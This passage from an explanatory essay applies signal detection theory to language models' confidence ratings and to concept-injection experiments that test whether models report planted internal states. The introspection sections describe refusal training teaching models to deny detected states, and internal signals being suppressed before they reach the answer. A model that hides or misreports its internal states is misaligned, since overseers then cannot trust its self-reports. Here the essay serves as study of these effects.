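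Efficiency can also be much lower than in these tasks. *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) reports an exploratory M-ratio of about 0.31 in a test of medical diagnosis. The meta-d' was 1.07, which implies a d' of about 3.5, so the model separated the diagnoses very well, but its confidence ratings reflected less than a third of that ability. Newer models were not reliably better. GPT-4.1 nano's confidence separated right from wrong answers better than GPT-5 nano's.

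### Open-ended questions

Jon-Paul Cacioli had to withdraw the M-ratios for open-ended questions in an early version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*. These questions lack the two kinds of stimulus normally used to calculate d', so he had treated the model's correct and wrong answers as the two kinds, and its level of confidence as its response to them.

Suppose a model is highly confident on 84% of its correct answers and 50% of its wrong ones. This method gives it a d' of z(0.84) − z(0.50), or about 1. Meta-d' is calculated from the same two percentages, so it is also about 1, and so is the ratio. If a second model is highly confident on 98% of its correct answers and 16% of its wrong ones, its confidence distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones far better. But its d' and meta-d' are both about 3, so its ratio is also about 1. The small remaining differences in the ratio between models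 mostly reflected whether confidence varied more among correct answers or among wrong ones.

The replacement measure asks how much of the uncertainty about whether an answer is right disappears once one knows the model's confidence. If a share p of the answers is right, the uncertainty in bits is

H = −p × log₂(p) − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

and the score is

(H before − average H after) / H before

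For example, Dayan's participant judged 998 tilted patches and was right on 86% of trials, so the uncertainty about whether a given answer was right is 0.593 bits. The uncertainty is 0.093 bits for her high-confidence answers and 0.793 bits for her low-confidence ones. The average, weighted by the number of trials, is 0.498 bits, so knowing her confidence removes 16% of the uncertainty.

The new measure works for any kind of question, but it compares confidence with perfect knowledge of which answers are right, while the M-ratio compares confidence with what the evidence allows. A low score on the new measure can therefore result from either weak evidence or poor self-monitoring.

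Cacioli used it on four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards. Each answered 8,000 factual questions at seven temperatures, for 224,000 trials in all. He measured confidence as the average log-probability of the words in each answer, rather than asking the models how sure they were. At the standard temperature, this measure removed between 15% (Gemma 2) and 30% (the base version of Llama 3) of the uncertainty on trivia questions, and between 9% and 16% on a second set of questions.

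Another error came to light after the first correction. The marking software often rejected correct answers that appeared inside longer sentences, and it missed 53% of one model's correct answers. Better marking raised Mistral's accuracy by 13 points and moved its confidence from most informative of the four models to third. The earlier finding that less accurate models had more informative confidence also disappeared. On the second set of questions, the models' ranks for accuracy and for informative confidence are now unrelated. The marking still makes mistakes, and about 18% of the answers it rejected in a later check were correct.

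The confidence of these small models still helps separate their right answers from their wrong ones. If the base version of Llama 3 gives only the more confident half of its answers, its accuracy on trivia rises from 48% to 74%. Gemma 2 gains less, from 63% to 80%. In every model, confidence is least informative on questions about science and technology.

One apparent similarity to human memory has held up less well. In recognition tests, the strength of people's memory evidence usually varies more for items they have seen before than for new ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) reported a similar imbalance in three small models, whose confidence varied more among correct answers than among wrong ones, but that study used the same faulty marking. The later analysis, which also grouped the confidence values differently, still finds the imbalance in two models, but Gemma 2 shows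 almost none and the base version of Llama 3 shows the opposite imbalance.

### Overconfidence on hard questions

Language models also show the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models on six sets of questions and found an average confidence of 88% and an accuracy of 79%. The models were overconfident on logic questions from a law school admission test, which they answered correctly 58.6% of the time. On science trivia and reading comprehension, where they did much better, all but the smallest were underconfident. A harder mix of questions would therefore have widened the overall gap of 9 points.

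Michael and colleagues also designed LifeEval, a test in which sorting the questions cannot exaggerate the effect. They told a model a person's sex and current age and asked it to guess the person's age at death. The model also gave the probability that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the real probability, so a question's difficulty doesn't depend on luck or the model's performance.

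The models were still overconfident on harder guesses and underconfident on easier ones. For guesses that had to be within one year, they averaged 34.2% confidence when the real probability of being right was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they averaged 80.5% when it was 92.0%.

Michael and colleagues measured the strength of the effect by how steeply overconfidence rises with difficulty. The slope would be 1 for a model that gave every question the same confidence, because its overconfidence would rise by one point for each point its probability of success fell. The slope would be 0 for a model whose confidence always matched its probability of success.

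| Model | Average confidence | Average probability of being right | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 0.60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 0.33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 0.05 |

Claude Haiku 3, a small model from 2024, was about as confident that its guess was within one year of the right answer as that it was within 20. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average slope of 0.17, compared with 0.73 for the six ordinary chat models. The hard-easy effect therefore varies between language models. Michael and colleagues attribute the effect in both people and models to confidence that responds too weakly to difficulty, so the statistical account of the human effect also applies to models.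 But each LifeEval question states how close the guess must be, so a lack of information cannot explain why Claude Haiku 3's confidence barely changed.

LifeEval is a poor guide to a model's self-knowledge because its probabilities depend on how much human lifespans vary. Someone with a life table could give perfect confidence ratings without knowing anything about the model. Reasoning models may do well because they can calculate the answer, and some models' training data may have included the life tables.

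Other findings are less consistent. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) describes work by Wen and colleagues in which larger models showed the human hard-easy pattern, while smaller ones were overconfident at every level of difficulty. It also cites an experiment in which longer reasoning made models more overconfident. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, mentions a finding that long chains of reasoning can raise accuracy while making confidence a worse guide to which answers are right. Good calibration on LifeEval does not rule this out, because calibration and metacognitive sensitivity are separate.

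The survey also cites experiments by Cash and colleagues in which models were mostly overconfident and, unlike people, had trouble adjusting their confidence afterwards to reflect how well they had done.

Misleading evidence seems to affect models much as it affects people. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026) gave models a graduate economics exam, with a red herring added to some of the problems. The models could identify the hardest problems, but on the rest, their difficulty ratings barely tracked whether they succeeded. The red herring hurt performance most on problems that a model had rated as easy. Part of this is unavoidable, since a model cannot do worse on a problem it already fails. But the pattern resembles the card puzzles, where students with a wrong rule were confident because nothing about the problem seemed hard.

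### A Dunning-Kruger pattern in code models

If overconfidence rises with difficulty, weak models should overestimate their accuracy more than strong ones. *Do Code Models Suffer from the Dunning-Kruger Effect?* (2025) reports this pattern in six models that answered multiple-choice questions about 37 programming languages. Weak models such as Mistral 7B and Phi-3 did so the most. Models were also more overconfident about rare languages, such as COBOL and Prolog, than about common ones such as Python.

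Luck on the test can exaggerate the human pattern, but it matters less here. Most languages had about 1,000 questions, so a model that is right 70% of the time would usually score within 1.5 percentage points of 70%. Even on Ceylon, which had the fewest questions (90), it would usually score within 5 points.

The rest of the statistical critique still applies, because nearly constant confidence would be enough to produce the pattern, as it was in the Covid-19 survey. That would be a fault in calibration, and it would matter to a programmer who relies on the model for COBOL. But it wouldn't show that a model's confidence gets worse at separating right answers from wrong ones where the model is weak, because constant confidence doesn't separate them anywhere.

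One of the study's measures makes the pattern almost inevitable. The researchers showed each model pairs of questions and asked which one it was more confident of answering. They converted the choices into ratings with the Elo system, which is used to rank chess players, and rescaled them from 0 to 1. These ratings show which questions a model is most sure of, but not how sure it is overall. A model that is 10% to 20% sure of its answers could get the same ratings as one that is 80% to 90% sure. Comparing the average rating with accuracy therefore tends to make weak models look overconfident and strong ones underconfident.

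The study's correlations do not resolve the question either, because they relate performance to the gap between stated confidence and these ratings, not the gap between confidence and accuracy. The first gap grew as performance improved, which is the opposite of what the Dunning-Kruger effect would suggest if that gap measured overestimation. The researchers leave open whether the effect is purely statistical.

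McIntosh and colleagues tested people's insight more directly by comparing metacognitive efficiency at different levels of skill. Servajean and Servajean's data allow a small version of that test. In the missing-word task, DeepSeek and Mistral had less than half of GPT-5's d', and their M-ratios were also lower, at 0.71 and 0.69 against 0.83. Kruger and Dunning would expect a gap in that direction, but Servajean and Servajean consider it too uncertain to be meaningful. Three models are also too few to show a general link between skill and efficiency.

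### Uneven confidence across subjects

A single score can hide large differences between subjects. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (Cacioli, 2026) collected answers and confidence ratings from 33 models on up to 1,500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a widely used test of academic and professional knowledge. Cacioli divided the questions into six groups and, for each group, calculated the chance that a correct answer had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one.

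Gemini 2.5 Pro had the widest range, which isn't visible in its overall score of 0.712. Its confidence was highly informative in applied and professional subjects such as law and medicine (0.889) but no better than chance in natural science (0.485).

Difficulty does not explain the contrast. The model got 96% of the science questions right and 90% of the applied ones, so its confidence was less informative on the questions it answered more accurately. People's confidence, by contrast, becomes uninformative when their performance approaches chance.

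However, the science figure rests on only seven wrong answers. It is about what we would expect if all seven, and about 97% of the correct answers, had the top rating. Cacioli resampled the data to estimate the uncertainty and got a narrow range, from 0.470 to 0.497. But resampling seven identical ratings can never produce a different one, so the real uncertainty is larger. Even if the model generally lowered its confidence on a fifth of its science errors, there would be about a 21% chance that it did so on none of these seven. A user would also lose little by relying on such a model in science, since it would almost always be confident and almost always be right.

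Cacioli warns against relying on any single model's profile. When he split the questions into random halves, each model's two profiles barely resembled each other (the typical correlation was 0.16). The average over all 33 models is more dependable. Confidence was most informative in applied subjects (0.750) and least informative in natural science (0.662) and formal reasoning, which includes mathematics and logic (0.655).

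Difficulty does not explain this order either. The models were least accurate in applied subjects (83%) and most accurate in the humanities (92%), where confidence was only moderately informative (0.688). Within models, accuracy was unrelated to how informative confidence was across the six groups. On the weak-evidence view, confidence should be more informative where performance is better, so that view does not account for these differences.

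Cacioli suggests that applied questions often depend on a specific fact, which a model either has or lacks, whereas on a formal problem a model can follow plausible steps to a wrong answer with no sign of the mistake. He did not examine the models' internal activity, so this is a hypothesis. If it is right, the models' unevenness between the two kinds of question has a human parallel in the people who solve every puzzle with the same wrong rule. In studies, people's metacognitive efficiency also differs between kinds of task, so unevenness alone does not distinguish models from people.

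The atlas also helps distinguish better knowledge from better self-monitoring. The overall score rose from 0.565 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.771 for Gemma 4 31B, both open models from Google. Cacioli looked at the questions that the older model had answered wrongly with at least 70% confidence. The newer model got 83% of them right but was almost as confident as the older one on the rest, so the improvement on these questions came mostly from fewer errors rather than lower confidence in wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1 in a different way. It corrected only 35% of such errors, but its average confidence on the remaining ones was 81%, compared with 89% for Opus 4.1.

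The atlas, like the study of open-ended questions, needed a correction. An early version said GPT-oss-120B had a peculiar failure of self-monitoring, with confidence that varied widely but was close to useless. But for 980 of the model's 1,500 answers, the software had found no confidence rating and filled in 50. On the 518 answers that Cacioli could use, the model scored 0.800, among the best in the atlas.

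### Willingness to answer and ability to tell

A model that often declines to answer may have a strict criterion for answering rather than knowledge of its limits. Ackerman (2026), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, distinguished these explanations with a method from research on animals, which cannot state their confidence but can skip a trial.

In Ackerman's Delegate Game, a model and a simulated teammate each answer 50 questions, and the model learns how well the teammate did. The model then gets new questions and must answer each one or delegate it to the teammate, aiming for the highest combined score. How often the model delegates reflects its criterion, and some models have a bias against delegating, which Ackerman attributes to their training. Which questions the model delegates reflects its ability to distinguish those it would answer correctly from those it would get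 wrong. Ackerman could check this because he already had each model's answers to the same questions.

The 17 models had some of this ability. They delegated more often when their own probabilities had been spread over several answers, even after Ackerman allowed for outward signs that a question was hard. But the strongest correlations were only about 0.3 to 0.5, and they varied between sets of questions. The models also relied heavily on the outward signs, which are all an outsider could use, sometimes instead of their own uncertainty. They judged themselves no better on factual questions than on reasoning questions, whereas Ackerman expects people to do better on factual ones.

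Ackerman's Second Chance Game tests whether a model can work out what it would have answered. The model is told that its earlier answer, which it cannot see, was wrong, and that it must choose a different one. A model that could predict itself perfectly would always change its answer. Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers on both sets of questions in a way that he could not explain by other strategies, such as answering more randomly. Models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure, whereas a person would probably find it easier to avoid an answer she had been sure of, because she could tell what it was. Many of the models in these games are now old, and he found that newer ones tended to do better at delegating.

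How researchers ask about confidence can matter as much as which model they test. For 20 of the models in the atlas, Cacioli also had results from another test, in which a model decides after each answer whether to keep or withdraw it. Scores on the two tests were unrelated. DeepSeek-R1 withdrew 95% of its correct answers, which suggests very poor self-judgement, but its stated confidence in the atlas was fairly informative (0.769). Three Gemma 3 models showed the opposite pattern. Their decisions about what to keep were usable, but their stated confidence was close to chance.

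Telling a model to be careful can also change more than its willingness to give an answer. When Servajean and Servajean warned GPT-5 about the risk of a particular answer, its criterion moved in the right direction, but in the missing-word task its sensitivity (d') changed as well, by up to 41%.

Some of the strongest current models differ widely in how readily they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this as a model's wrong answers to factual questions divided by all the questions it failed to answer correctly, including those it declined. In November 2026 this rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In the firm's October results it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. Lack of knowledge does not explain GPT-6.2 Astra's guessing, since only Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate on the same test, according to Artificial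 Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

The criterion for answering could alone account for a difference this large. For example, a hypothetical model would get 500 of 1,000 questions right if it had to answer them all. Its internal sureness averages 1.5 for the questions it would get right and 0 for the others, with a spread of 1 in each group. It answers whenever its sureness exceeds the criterion.

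| Criterion for answering | Right | Wrong | Declined | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 482 | 309 | 209 | 60% |
| 1.5 | 250 | 33 | 717 | 4% |

The model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones equally well in both rows. With the strict criterion it makes far fewer errors, but it withholds 250 answers that would have been right, compared with 18 under the lenient one. A model with better self-knowledge could reach a guessing rate of 4% while withholding few correct answers. Gemini 4 Argon's low rate is therefore useful for avoiding false answers, but it doesn't establish whether the model is also better at judging itself. To find out, researchers would need to make it answer the questions it declined and count how many it got right.

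## Whether AI reports of planted internal states behave like detection near threshold

Concept injection lets researchers vary the strength of a planted state as they would vary the contrast of an image. If models detect planted states as people detect faint stimuli, a model should miss most weak injections and few strong ones, and its false alarms should depend only on its criterion for answering "yes".

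### Weak, moderate and strong injections

Before asking Claude models about injected thoughts, Lindsey told them that he would inject one on half of the trials. The concepts came from a list of 50 words such as "dust", "trumpets" and "secrecy". He tried strengths of 1, 2, 4 and 8 at many layers, with 50 trials for each combination. The injection continued while the model wrote its answer.

An answer counted as a success if it made sense, reported an injected thought and correctly named the concept, without naming the concept before reporting the thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. None of the standard Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4 and 4.1, both from 2025, were the newest and most capable models in the study.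 Among the other models, capability did not predict success well, so these results are a poor basis for guessing how today's stronger models would do.

After weak injections, the model usually reported noticing nothing, as a threshold account predicts. Strengths 2 and 4 worked best. Stronger injections made the reports worse, and the model wrote about the concept instead of reporting its presence. An injection of "vegetables", for example, produced the remark that fruits and vegetables "are good for me". At the highest strengths, the text was often garbled.

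Simple threshold models don't predict this decline. In signal detection theory, a stronger stimulus moves the internal response farther past the criterion, so detection can only improve. An injection probably both supplies the signal and disrupts the system that has to report it. A high dose of a sedative would similarly impair a person's ability to report its effects.

The size of the decline also depends on how researchers count garbled answers. Lindsey counted them as failures, whereas Lederman and Mahowald (2026) left them out in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*. Suppose a strong injection garbles 60 of 100 answers and the model reports a thought in 30 of the other 40. Its detection rate is 30% by Lindsey's method and 75% by theirs. The model may therefore still detect a strong injection when it can no longer report it.

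Detection depended on what was injected as well as on its strength. Opus 4.1 missed some concepts at strengths that were sufficient for others, and it did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It detected no random patterns until they were as large as a concept at strength 8, and then it detected 9 in 100. Sometimes an injected concept visibly affected an answer that reported no injection. After an injection of "ocean", for example, the model wrote that it detected nothing and added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed".

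If the model detects 20% of injections, its "yes" is much more informative than its "no". In 100 trials with an injection and 100 without, it would report 20 of the injections, miss 80, and correctly answer "no" on nearly all of the other 100. Nearly every "yes" would be right, but only about 56% of its "no" answers would be (roughly 100 of 180), which is barely better than chance. When a signal varies a great deal, people's reports that a stimulus was absent can be uninformative for a similar reason.

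Zero false alarms in 100 trials still leaves d' uncertain. A model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would get through 100 trials without one about 5% of the time. If that model detected 20% of injections, its d' would be about 1.0, but with a true false-alarm rate of 0.1% it would be about 2.2. The wording of the question also matters. When Lindsey simply asked Opus 4.1 whether it was experiencing anything unusual, it said "yes" on 20% of trials without an injection and 42% of trials with one. Those rates give a d' of about 0.6, and only 2 of the 50 answers with an injection suggested any awareness of the injected concept.

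### A learned habit of answering "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of such reports inside open models, mainly Google's Gemma 3 27B. They divided the model's activity into features that each respond to a recognisable kind of content, and found two groups of features that influence the answer.

The first group contains hundreds of thousands of features that become more active as an injection gets stronger. Many respond only to certain concepts. For instance, a feature for geological terms responds to an injection of "granite". No small set of these features makes much difference by itself.

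The second group consists of about 200 features that promote the answer "no". They are typically most active when there is no injection, and the first group suppresses them when there is one. Many of them also respond to ordinary text that leads up to a refusal or a negative reply. When Macar and colleagues reset these features to their no-injection values on trials with an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they gave the features their injection values on trials without an injection, the model falsely reported a planted thought on up to 25.1% of trials.

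The default answer is "no", and many weak pieces of evidence have to overcome it. This resembles a strict criterion in signal detection, except that the cut-off is not fixed, because the features that produce the "no" respond to the evidence.

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* reports a similar division in three smaller models. The models had to identify which of ten positions in a text an injection had altered, or answer "none". One set of components influenced whether a model reported a change, and another influenced which position it named. Gemma 3 12B named the right position on 66% of trials with an injection and correctly answered "none" on 88% of trials without one. The study used concepts that the models had located well in preliminary tests, so these rates are higher than they would be for concepts in general.

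How often Llama 3.1 8B answered "none" depended heavily on how the researchers labelled the positions. On trials without an injection, it correctly answered "none" 97% of the time when the labels were letters in alphabetical order, but only 13% of the time when they were digits in a random order. People also shift their criterion when instructions or rewards change, but this change of labels was no reason to shift it.

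The tendency to answer "no" comes from the later stages of training, when a model that can already predict text learns how to respond to users. Before those stages, Gemma 3 27B reported a thought on about 40% of trials with an injection and 42% of trials without one, so its d' was about zero. Lindsey also found that Claude models at this early stage reported a thought no more often when one had been injected than when none had.

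Macar and colleagues used published versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from each stage of its training to trace when the model became able to detect planted states. The ability appeared when the model learned from pairs of responses, one marked as better than the other. Learning to imitate good responses did not produce it. In a separate test, they trained the model on 5,000 such pairs, and its detection rate then exceeded its false-alarm rate by 14.4 percentage points. When they assigned the "better" and "worse" labels at random, the difference was 0.6 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

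A faint image has a threshold because the observer's responses to it vary from trial to trial. In Gemma, much of the variation is between concepts. Macar and colleagues tested 500 concepts 100 times each at the same strength, and the average detection rate was 38%. But the model detected 55 of the concepts at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. It always detected "garlic" and never detected "silk" or "irony". The average therefore describes few of the concepts, and the size of the added pattern explained little of the difference between them.

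One test did produce a curve like those from perception experiments. Macar and colleagues started with the average pattern for concepts the model usually missed and moved it in steps towards the average for concepts it usually detected. Detection rose along an S-shaped curve, reaching 50% slightly beyond the average for detected concepts. However, each step changed the pattern's content as well as its detectability. Patterns nearer the detected end were more closely associated with concrete and factual material, so the steps are not quite equivalent to increases in an image's contrast.

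### Sensitivity or criterion

Macar and colleagues suspected that training chatbots to refuse some requests also teaches them to deny having thoughts. When they weakened Gemma's tendency to refuse, its detection rate for injections at strength 2 rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and its false-alarm rate rose from 0% to 7.3%.

The formulas for d' and the criterion help separate better detection from a greater willingness to say "yes". After the change, z(0.638) is 0.353 and z(0.073) is −1.454, so d' is 0.353 + 1.454, or about 1.81. The same calculation is impossible for the original model because z(0) is infinite. An observed rate of 0% could reflect a true rate of one in 200 or one in 2,000.

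| Gemma 3 27B | Detection | False alarms | d' | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before, if the true false-alarm rate was 0.5% | 10.8% | 0.5% | 1.34 | 1.91 |
| Before, if it was 0.05% | 10.8% | 0.05% | 2.05 | 2.26 |
| After | 63.8% | 7.3% | 1.81 | 0.55 |

The criterion fell sharply in either case, but sensitivity may have risen, fallen or stayed the same. Sensitivity would be unchanged if the original false-alarm rate was 0.12%, or about one in 850, and a few hundred trials without a false alarm are too few to distinguish that rate from nearby ones.

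These figures also depend on the assumption that the model's internal responses vary equally with and without an injection. The large differences between concepts suggest that they vary more with an injection. If the spread is twice as large with an injection, a change of criterion alone can account for both detection rates. The false alarm rate before the change would then be about two per million trials, which fits the observed 0%. A gain in sensitivity is therefore possible, but isn't needed to explain the data.

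Even the original 0% applies only to one form of the prompt, in which each question had a trial number from 1 to 10. Macar and colleagues found that some higher numbers led the model to invent thoughts, and "Trial 30" reliably made it report apples.

### A general shift towards "yes"

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) checked whether injections simply push Llama 3.1 8B towards "yes", as they do in some other small models. They injected concepts while the model read a sentence and asked it whether it had detected an injected thought there. They measured how far the injection shifted the model's usual preference between "yes" and "no", rather than counting its answers. By this measure, the model seemed to detect 97.3% of the strongest injections at the earliest layer.

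They then made the same injections but asked questions whose correct answer is "no", such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The preference for "yes" rose by almost the same amount. For the strongest injections at the earliest layer, it rose by 3.19 units when the question was about injected thoughts and by 3.22 when it was about unrelated facts. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the correlation between the two shifts was 0.999.

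The shift is measured as a difference in log-probability, so it can be converted into a probability of answering "yes". Without an injection, the log-probability of "no" was 3.96 higher than that of "yes", which gives "yes" a probability of about 2%. A shift of 3.19 raises that to about 32%. Counting the extra "yes" answers as detections would be a mistake, because the injection also pushed the model toward "yes" when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater.

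This result does not carry over directly to larger models such as Opus 4.1, in which Lindsey found no such shift. Macar and colleagues tested Gemma in a different way. If a pattern worked only by pushing the model towards "yes", the opposite pattern should push it towards "no". They took pairs of concepts that the model usually detected and injected the difference between the two patterns in each direction. In 23.3% of the pairs, the model reported a thought both times.

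Lederman and Mahowald used stricter control questions on two of the largest open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B, and found that the bias does not disappear with size. Neither model gave a false alarm in trials without an injection (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). But when Qwen had an injection and was asked whether a different model had one, it often said "yes", at many layers as often as when it was asked about itself. At one of its better layers, it claimed on 29% of trials to feel as though it had hands, and on 16.3% it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow.

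At the better layers, Qwen reported its own injections more often than it agreed to any of these claims, so Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some genuine detection remains. How much remains depends on the choice of control. At the layer where it did best, Qwen reported 54% of injections. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, that would give a d' of about 2.4. If the 29% for the question about hands is the appropriate false-alarm rate, d' is only about 0.65. (This comparison is rough, because the 54% is an average over several strengths and the 29% comes from one.)

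### Telling a stronger injection from a weaker one

Hahami and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B which of two sentences had the stronger injection. A shift towards "yes" would not help the model choose. Peters and Lau similarly avoided the effect of the criterion by having people compare two of their own answers. Hahami and colleagues injected the same concept into both sentences at different strengths, then swapped the strengths and asked again, so that a preference for the first or second sentence would cancel out.

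The small model that had failed the yes-or-no test did well on this one. With injections at the third layer and strengths of 3 and 7, it favoured the right sentence 83% of the time (guessing would give 50%). It could also tell which of ten sentences had an injection with up to 88% accuracy (guessing would give 10%). The yes-or-no test had therefore missed a real sensitivity to the injections. However, Hahami and colleagues again measured shifts in the model's preferences rather than its actual answers, so a user reading those answers could see lower accuracy.

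The model did better with strengths of 3 and 7 than with 3 and 5, which are closer together. Its accuracy for 2 and 6 was only 73%, which is harder to explain. In much of human perception, including judgements of weight and brightness, performance depends on the ratio between two stimuli. The ratio is 3 for 2 and 6 but about 2.3 for 3 and 7, so a ratio rule predicts better performance on 2 and 6. A rule based on the difference predicts equal performance, since both pairs differ by 4.

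The model's internal response may grow faster than the strength of the injection. If it grew with, say, the square of the strength, the responses to strengths 3 and 7 would differ by 40 units (49 − 9), and the responses to 2 and 6 by 32 (36 − 4). People also depart from the ratio rule when stimuli are very faint, so the reversal could result from working close to threshold rather than from a basic difference between models and people. Two accuracy figures from one layer of one model are too little evidence to settle this.

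Success also depended on where the injection was made. The model compared strengths best when the injection was in the first few of its 32 layers, and it did no better than chance from about the fifteenth layer onwards. Hahami and colleagues found that the later layers gradually turn the disturbance into an answer while the network also damps it down. Even a strong injection can therefore go unreported if it comes so late that too few layers remain to do this. A faint image differs in this respect because it always enters through the eye, whatever its contrast.

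Another way to avoid the yes-or-no question is to ask for graded ratings. In an experiment in *Don't Ask* (2026), models rated their own states with numbers while researchers pushed the models' activations towards or away from the state being rated. The rating moved significantly in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations of model and concept. The push continued while the model read the question and gave its rating, so the experiment can't show whether the model was reporting its earlier state or the push changed the number directly.

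### Signals that do not reach the answer

Some models miss an injection despite strong evidence inside the network. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder 32B during the first exchange of a conversation, then removed them before asking about them so that the injection could not directly disturb the answer. They also fixed the words of that exchange in advance, so the model could not detect the injection from its own writing. It had access only to traces of the injection in the stored activations from the earlier text.

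When Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model a plain question, the probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. The answers alone would suggest that the model had noticed nothing. The researchers then converted the activations at each layer into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. A difference between trials with and without an injection appeared from about the 48th of the model's 64 layers, was largest around the 60th, and shrank greatly in the last two or three.

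The model's answers reflected the injection more strongly when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might have access to its earlier states. The probability of "yes" then rose to 39.9% after an injection but only to 0.8% without one. Treated as hit and false-alarm rates, the probabilities imply a d' of about 0.1 with the plain question and 2.2 with the document. A looser criterion alone would not explain this change, because it would have raised false alarms much more. So the d' of a model's answers can depend on the prompt even when the planted state is identical.

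Some of the effect may be due to general uncertainty. The injections barely affected answers to plain factual questions, but they raised the probability of "yes" by up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. Under some prompts, answers to those questions shifted more than answers to the question about injections. The document had the opposite effect on Llama 3.3 70B, lowering its accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%.

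Lederman and Mahowald found the same loss in their larger models. When the models denied having an injected thought, the odds of "yes" over "no" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without an injection. The last layers then suppressed "yes". Injections had no such effect on simple questions with the answer "no", so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain the increase in the middle layers.

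The criterion for answering yes or no can hide a weak signal completely. When Ferrara altered one model's activations, its confidence changed but its yes-or-no answer did not. In a randomly chosen pair of one altered and one unaltered trial, the altered trial has the lower confidence about 65% of the time, which corresponds to a d' of about 0.5. A yes-or-no test does not register this weak evidence. In the study of pain states, Ferrara likewise found that a state could change a model's behaviour and could still be read from its activations where the answer forms, yet the model's reports exceeded those in matched control conditions only once, by 2.2 percentage points.

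The closest human parallel to these misses is a person who answers correctly about a stimulus but denies seeing it. Careful experiments have rarely confirmed that this happens.

### Noticing an injection without knowing what it is

Models often report that something is there but name the wrong concept. At their best layers, the two models Lederman and Mahowald tested reported 54% and 32% of injections, but neither correctly named the concept in more than 14% at any layer. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common things, regardless of the injected concept.

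If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their wrong answers should resemble that concept, just as a person who half sees a "C" might say "G" but would be unlikely to say "X". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but have little access to what it is. On their account, models name the concept correctly mostly because the injection itself makes them more likely to say the word.

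They tested this by making the injected concept visible in the conversation. Before the question, they made the model appear to say the word, such as "Bread", for no reason. This raised correct naming more than detection. In Qwen, naming rose by up to 17.7 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for detection. Neither model had any false alarms when the stray word appeared without an injection. When they stopped the injection before Qwen began to answer, it named the concept correctly much less often. Macar and colleagues also found that detection and naming depend on largely different parts of Gemma, with naming in later layers.

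Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about content. They injected one of nine concepts, removed it, and asked the model to choose from a numbered list. Under the most favourable prompt, they could identify "programming" from the model's later layers 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Overall, the model's choices carried 1.66 bits of information, out of a possible 3.17, about which concept had been injected. Random noise could not produce that result. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the experiment does not clearly separate recognition of the concept from a lingering tendency to favour the word.

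If their account is right, the threshold in these experiments is a threshold for detecting disturbance, as Singh and colleagues suspected from their tests with strange prompts.

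## Whether training and better questions can remove the weakness

Whether training can improve a poor self-judgement depends on why it is poor. If a person's confidence already reflects all the available evidence, practice at self-monitoring cannot improve it. Better evidence, such as a longer look at the patch, would narrow the unreliable zone around a boundary, but some cases would still be too close to the boundary to judge reliably. Williamson's margin for error also shrinks as noise decreases, but does not vanish.

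If self-monitoring wastes evidence, training can recover only the wasted evidence. For the man with a d' of 2 and an M-ratio of 0.5, training could at best reduce the share of wrong answers given with high confidence from 22% to the ideal observer's 14%. If the fault is only a habit of reporting, such as Gemma's tendency to deny that thoughts were injected, training might remove most of it.

### Feedback on confidence in people

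Practice alone doesn't seem to improve self-judgement. In *Metacognitive Confidence Increases with, but Does Not Determine, Visual Perceptual Learning*, people's accuracy and confidence rose together as they practised a visual task, but their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than before.

Carpenter, Sherman and colleagues (2019), in *Domain-General Enhancements of Metacognitive Ability Through Adaptive Training*, gave people feedback on the confidence ratings themselves. Over eight sessions of 270 trials, 61 people judged which of two images had brighter lines and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. After every 27 trials, 29 of them earned points for how well their ratings had matched their accuracy, and the other 32 for the difficulty level they had reached. The software adjusted the brightness to keep everyone right about 75% of the time, so better eyesight could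 not explain a change in self-judgement.

The score for the confidence ratings on each trial was

1 − (a − p)²

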